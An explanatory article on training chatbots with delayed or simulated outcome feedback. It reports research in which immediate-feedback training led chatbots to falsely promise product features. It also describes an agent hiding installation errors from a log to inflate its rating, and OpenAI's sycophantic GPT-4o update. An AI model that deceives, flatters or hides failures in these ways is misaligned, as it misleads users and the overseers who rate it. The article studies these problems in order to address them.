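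For example, suppose a set has a 20% chance of having 8K. A shopper who buys it gains 1 if it does and loses 1 if it doesn't. An honest chatbot says that the details don't mention 8K, and the shopper leaves with nothing, which is worth 0 under both formulas. Another chatbot promises 8K, and the shopper becomes 95% sure of it and buys the set:

foresight value = 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.90

hindsight value = 0.20 × 1 − 0.80 × 1 = −0.60

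Training favours the false promise if it uses the foresight value and honesty if it uses the hindsight value. Hindsight training can favour honesty even if the simulator is inaccurate. In this example, it would favour the false promise only if the simulator put the chance of 8K above 50%.

The rater also has to see far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues assume that each later period matters a little less than the one before, by a factor γ. If the best and worst possible results in any period differ by R, then stopping after N periods can distort a comparison of two answers by at most

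γᴺ⁺¹ × R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit falls from 9 points with no hindsight to about 1.1 after 20 periods. A television buyer may see most of what matters within a day, while someone who changed careers might need years. The proof assumes that, apart from random error, raters prefer whichever answer led to the better result, so it treats judging by outcomes as correct.

### How the training works

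In a 2024 version of the paper, Liang and colleagues concluded from their theory that simply delaying people's feedback would reduce the problem. Their training method avoids the delay by simulating the outcome:

1. **Answer.** The chatbot talks to a simulated customer. It can see the product details, and the customer can't.
2. **Decision.** A larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, plays the customer. It reasons about the conversation and then buys one of three products or none.
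3. **Outcome.** The simulator works out what the customer would discover, such as whether the product meets the requirement.
4. **Feedback.** The simulated customer compares two such visits, each to a different store's chatbot, and picks the more satisfactory service.
5. **Update.** The researchers adjust the chatbot so that it produces more answers like the preferred ones.

They tried two main ways to do the last step. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) scores the chatbot's new answers with a reward model, as in standard RLHF, and adds a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) adjusts the chatbot directly on each pair, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

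As a baseline, the researchers trained other chatbots in the same way but left out the outcome. Each task used 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

### What the training changed

In the final results for the shopping task with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, immediate feedback steadily raised the simulated customers' satisfaction during training, while their true utility fell sharply. With hindsight feedback, both rose. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

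| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A satisfaction score of 0.97 is about 4.9 out of 5, yet a utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought a product that didn't meet their requirement. PPO with immediate feedback did significantly more damage than DPO, perhaps because the chatbot kept trying new answers and had more chances to find ones that pleased customers.

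The same pattern appeared when an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model recommended restaurants and online courses. The researchers also used a set of tests called TrustLLM to check whether training on shopping alone had changed Llama 3's behavior outside shopping.

| Version of Llama 3 | Average accuracy on hallucination tests | Sycophancy (lower is better) | Refused to reveal private data |
|---|---|---|---|
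| Before this training | 0.44 | 0.685 | 62% |
| Immediate feedback | 0.43 | 0.700 | 58% |
| Hindsight | 0.50 | 0.667 | 71% |

The sycophancy score measures how much the model's answers shift when the user states a different preference. Hindsight training barely improved it, which is unsurprising, since there is little to gain from flattering a simulated shopper with a fixed requirement. The gains in accuracy and privacy were larger. The hindsight version also did better than the immediate-feedback version on TruthfulQA, where models choose between a true answer and a tempting false one.

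These small models were released in 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than today's. None of the training feedback came from people. To check the simulated customer, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of chatbots, and its judgments matched the majority's for all ten. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a model that matched the majority only 74% of the time would still match it on all ten pairs about once in 20 attempts. The strongest support from real people is the shopping experiment, where customers of the hindsight chatbot made better purchases.

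### When raters see only part of the work

Raters can also be misled about what an AI has already done. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this mathematically. In its main example, an AI agent installs two pieces of software and the rater sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the second installation then fails, the log shows nothing about it, and the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried.

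Suppose the rater gives −5 to a visible failure, −6 to a hidden one and 0 to an installation that the agent skipped. If the rater thinks a blank log hides a failure with probability p, a blank log scores −6p on average, which is better than −5 whenever p is below about 83%. The agent therefore scores better by hiding a failure unless the rater is very suspicious, even though the rater likes hidden failures least.

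Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when an AI looks better because the rater overestimates it more. They also describe *overjustification*, where the AI does worse work to make its good work visible, like a student who spends a whole meeting with an adviser going over last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step. Suppose the same events always produce the same log, and an AI scores best with such raters but isn't truly the best. Lang and colleagues proved that this AI must do at least one of these two things compared with a truly best AI that scores lower.

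A later rating would help here if the user tried to run the software and found it missing, but not if the AI also controlled what the user learned about the outcome. Lang and colleagues imagine an AI that manages someone's savings and assures them that the investments are growing when they aren't, so the owner's second rating would be as misinformed as the first.

Another remedy is to train with an explicit model of what the rater can and can't see. In four tests with a simulated rater, this method found the best behaviour three times, and ordinary training never did. But the tests were tiny decision problems, and the researchers knew exactly what the rater believed, which isn't known for real people.

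### What OpenAI learned from withdrawing GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began restoring the previous version three days later. The company said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of memory and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought the ratings were often useful, since "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". But it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it didn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

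Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the update, so the company released it. It later said this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That might catch advice that users come to regret, but it would help less against flattery that they continue to believe.

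### Does the later rating reward luck?

If one train makes a connection on 80% of days and another on 60%, and a developer compares one traveller on each, only one of the two travellers will make the connection in 44% of comparisons. In more than a quarter of those, it will be the traveller on the less reliable train.

Averaging over more travellers quickly reduces this problem. The worse train comes out ahead about 6% of the time with 20 travellers on each train, and less than 0.1% of the time with 100 on each. A simulator can also replay the same advice many times, which no real traveller can do.

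But averaging can't remove outcome bias. Take a risk that is worth running and pays off 60% of the time, and a safe option that always works. Raters who haven't heard the outcome give the risky advice 4.2 and the safe advice 4.0. If success raises a rating by 0.3 points and failure lowers it by 0.8, the average later ratings are

risky advice: 4.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 4.06

safe advice: 4.0 + 0.3 = 4.30

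The order has reversed, and more data would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. A chatbot trained on these ratings would become too cautious.

Hiring expert raters may not stop outcomes from influencing the ratings. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored diagnostic decisions from 1 to 10, where 5 or below meant insufficient. The cases differed only in a final sentence about how the patient fared. The average score was 6.26 after good outcomes and 5.25 after bad ones. Supervisors also wrote more criticism after bad outcomes, although most of their comments were about the trainee's process.

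### Late outcomes and imperfect simulators

Real outcomes arrive late, and most users never report them, but the number of ratings needed may not be the main obstacle. The training set for each of Liang and colleagues' tasks held 10,000 comparisons, or 20,000 conversations if none appeared twice. In the everyday study with the BITE browser extension, eight people gave 71 later ratings in two weeks. At that rate, about 2,300 people could give 20,000 in the same time, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. It would be harder to make sure that the people who reported back were typical users. The developer might also have replaced the model that gave the advice by the time the outcome was known.

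Simulation avoids the wait but introduces errors. Liang and colleagues argue that these errors are tolerable because the chatbot can't influence them. When they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the small chatbot's own model, utility after PPO training fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than with immediate feedback.

However, a chatbot can benefit from an error it doesn't influence if the error always goes in the same direction. If a simulator always overrates one brand of television, training will favour recommending that brand. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes the same danger with AI judges of code, which tend to reward tidy code and overlook faults that appear only when the program runs.

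Whether a television has 8K is also an easy outcome to simulate. A simulator could much more easily make consistent mistakes when predicting how someone will feel two years after leaving a job. Developers could check its predictions against a small sample of real outcomes and stop relying on it for subjects where it does badly.

### Would chatbots avoid claims that people can check?

If a chatbot loses points for false claims but not for vague ones, training may produce vague answers. The hindsight chatbot that left out the cheaper dishwasher may be an early example. Liang and colleagues attribute the omission to partial hindsight, since the buyer learned nothing about the machines they hadn't bought. They warn that such training might still encourage a chatbot to conceal or misstate prices.

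In a shop, showing the rater the details of every product would remove that incentive. For open-ended advice, raters could compare the answer with the most useful honest answer the chatbot could have given, so an empty answer would score badly even if nothing in it was false.

### Do AI judges show outcome bias?

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, so it matters whether these models share people's outcome bias. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this by having an AI judge rate the same AI answer after different outcomes, with the odds known. *Twin-2K-500* came fairly close. Its simulated survey participants showed no significant outcome bias about the heart operation, but they were imitating particular people and judging a physician rather than an AI answer.

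*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studied a related problem in 11 current models. Each model read about an agent that had used the more reliable of two tools and failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from this, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and chose a tool for the next run. The fresh session could also see a log of at least 180 past runs of each tool, enough to show clearly which was better.

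The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson from the chance failure, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. The effect was much smaller when they read in the log that failures were independent, which suggests that some of the switching was a reasonable guess that the tool had broken. Telling the models to judge the decision by what was known beforehand reduced the 11.6% to 7.5%.

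The bad luck affected the next choice of six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, while any such effect in the Claude and GPT models was small. Nakayashiki also cites a 2024 replication by Almeida and colleagues in which hindsight affected language models' judgements of legal responsibility much more than people's.

In other studies, the outcome was informative, so changing the score could be justified. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI judges score 1,255 attempts to write a test that would detect a software bug. They then told the judges whether each test had run and failed on the faulty code, as a good test should. The largest judge initially had about a 73% chance of scoring a random successful attempt above a random unsuccessful one, and this information raised that chance by about 10 percentage points. Showing the judge the correct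 fix for the bug made no clear difference.

The judges were right to use the result, because every successful test had failed on the faulty code. But only 29% of the tests that failed on that code were successful, so a judge that relied only on the visible result would have approved many bad tests. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a similar known bias, that AI judges may overlook faulty reasoning when the final answer is correct.

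Having an AI judge re-rate its own scores creates another difficulty, because earlier scores can pull later ones towards them. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines this effect. In the case where the researchers tried to reduce it, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning worked. It would be safer to get the second rating from a fresh session that can't see the first.

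### Which target suits which kind of advice?

The three possible targets often disagree. The table shows how each would probably score four answers.

| What happened | Later rating | Quality given what was knowable | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot falsely promised 8K, and the buyer found out | Low | Low | Low |
| The chatbot guessed that a set plays 3D films, stated it as fact and was right | High | Low | High |
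| The chatbot recommended the better train, which missed the connection | Often low | High | Low |
| The chatbot turned a user against a loyal friend, and the user never learned the truth | Often high | Low | Low, if anyone measures it |

The later rating suits advice whose value depends on the user's own experience, such as a recipe or a film recommendation, because only the user can say whether they enjoyed the result. This holds only if the user finds out what they need to know to judge it.

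Rating answers by what was knowable at the time suits advice that involves a lot of chance, or rare disasters that most users will never experience. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues against using outcomes here because they depend partly on events outside the decision-maker's control, so they measure decision quality only under strong assumptions. Rating by what was knowable is also the only one of the three targets that penalizes a lucky guess.

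The difficulty is establishing what was knowable at the time. *Counsel* (2026) does this for AI agents by giving an AI judge only the information the agent had at each step. This works less well for historical decisions, because the judge may have learned what happened next during training. According to *HindsightBench* (2026), a model asked to trade as if it were September 2008 can draw on its knowledge of the crash, and earlier research found that hiding companies' names doesn't fully prevent this.

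Judges also need to be asked the right question. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three AI judges assess explanations of why a system had refused a request. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave high marks to 84% to 89% of the explanations and could barely tell which would help. When asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved, one of the judges ranked a helpful explanation above an unhelpful one about 96% of the time. So a judge that is asked about consequences can sometimes predict them well without having seen them.

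Measured outcomes suit tasks with frequent, clear results, such as code that has to pass tests. They avoid raters' biases altogether, and they would give full credit for the successes of the risky advice that was rated lower. But they can reward bad reasoning that happens to work. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites earlier work in mathematics, where feedback on each step trained better checkers than feedback on the final answer alone. Outcomes also miss whatever nobody thought to measure, such as a chatbot's rudeness to a customer when the shop records only whether the television had 8K.

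### Ranking needs less data than training

Delayed ratings and outcomes are more practical for ranking than for training, because a developer choosing between two finished systems needs only a reliable average for each. Using these ratings and outcomes can also change the ranking. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) reports that an AI judge gave its top rank to the system whose decisions led to the worst outcomes. That system recommended too many interventions in long, confident answers, which AI judges tend to rate highly. The finding comes from one task and one family of judges, and the researchers calculated the outcomes instead of observing them.

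In the shopping experiment, people's first ratings of the two chatbots differed by 0.05 points, and their second ratings differed by 1.06 points. Given the spread of the second ratings, a company would need only about 25 users of each chatbot for an 80% chance of detecting a 1.06-point difference. With so few users needed, it could wait for their second ratings before deciding which chatbot to release.
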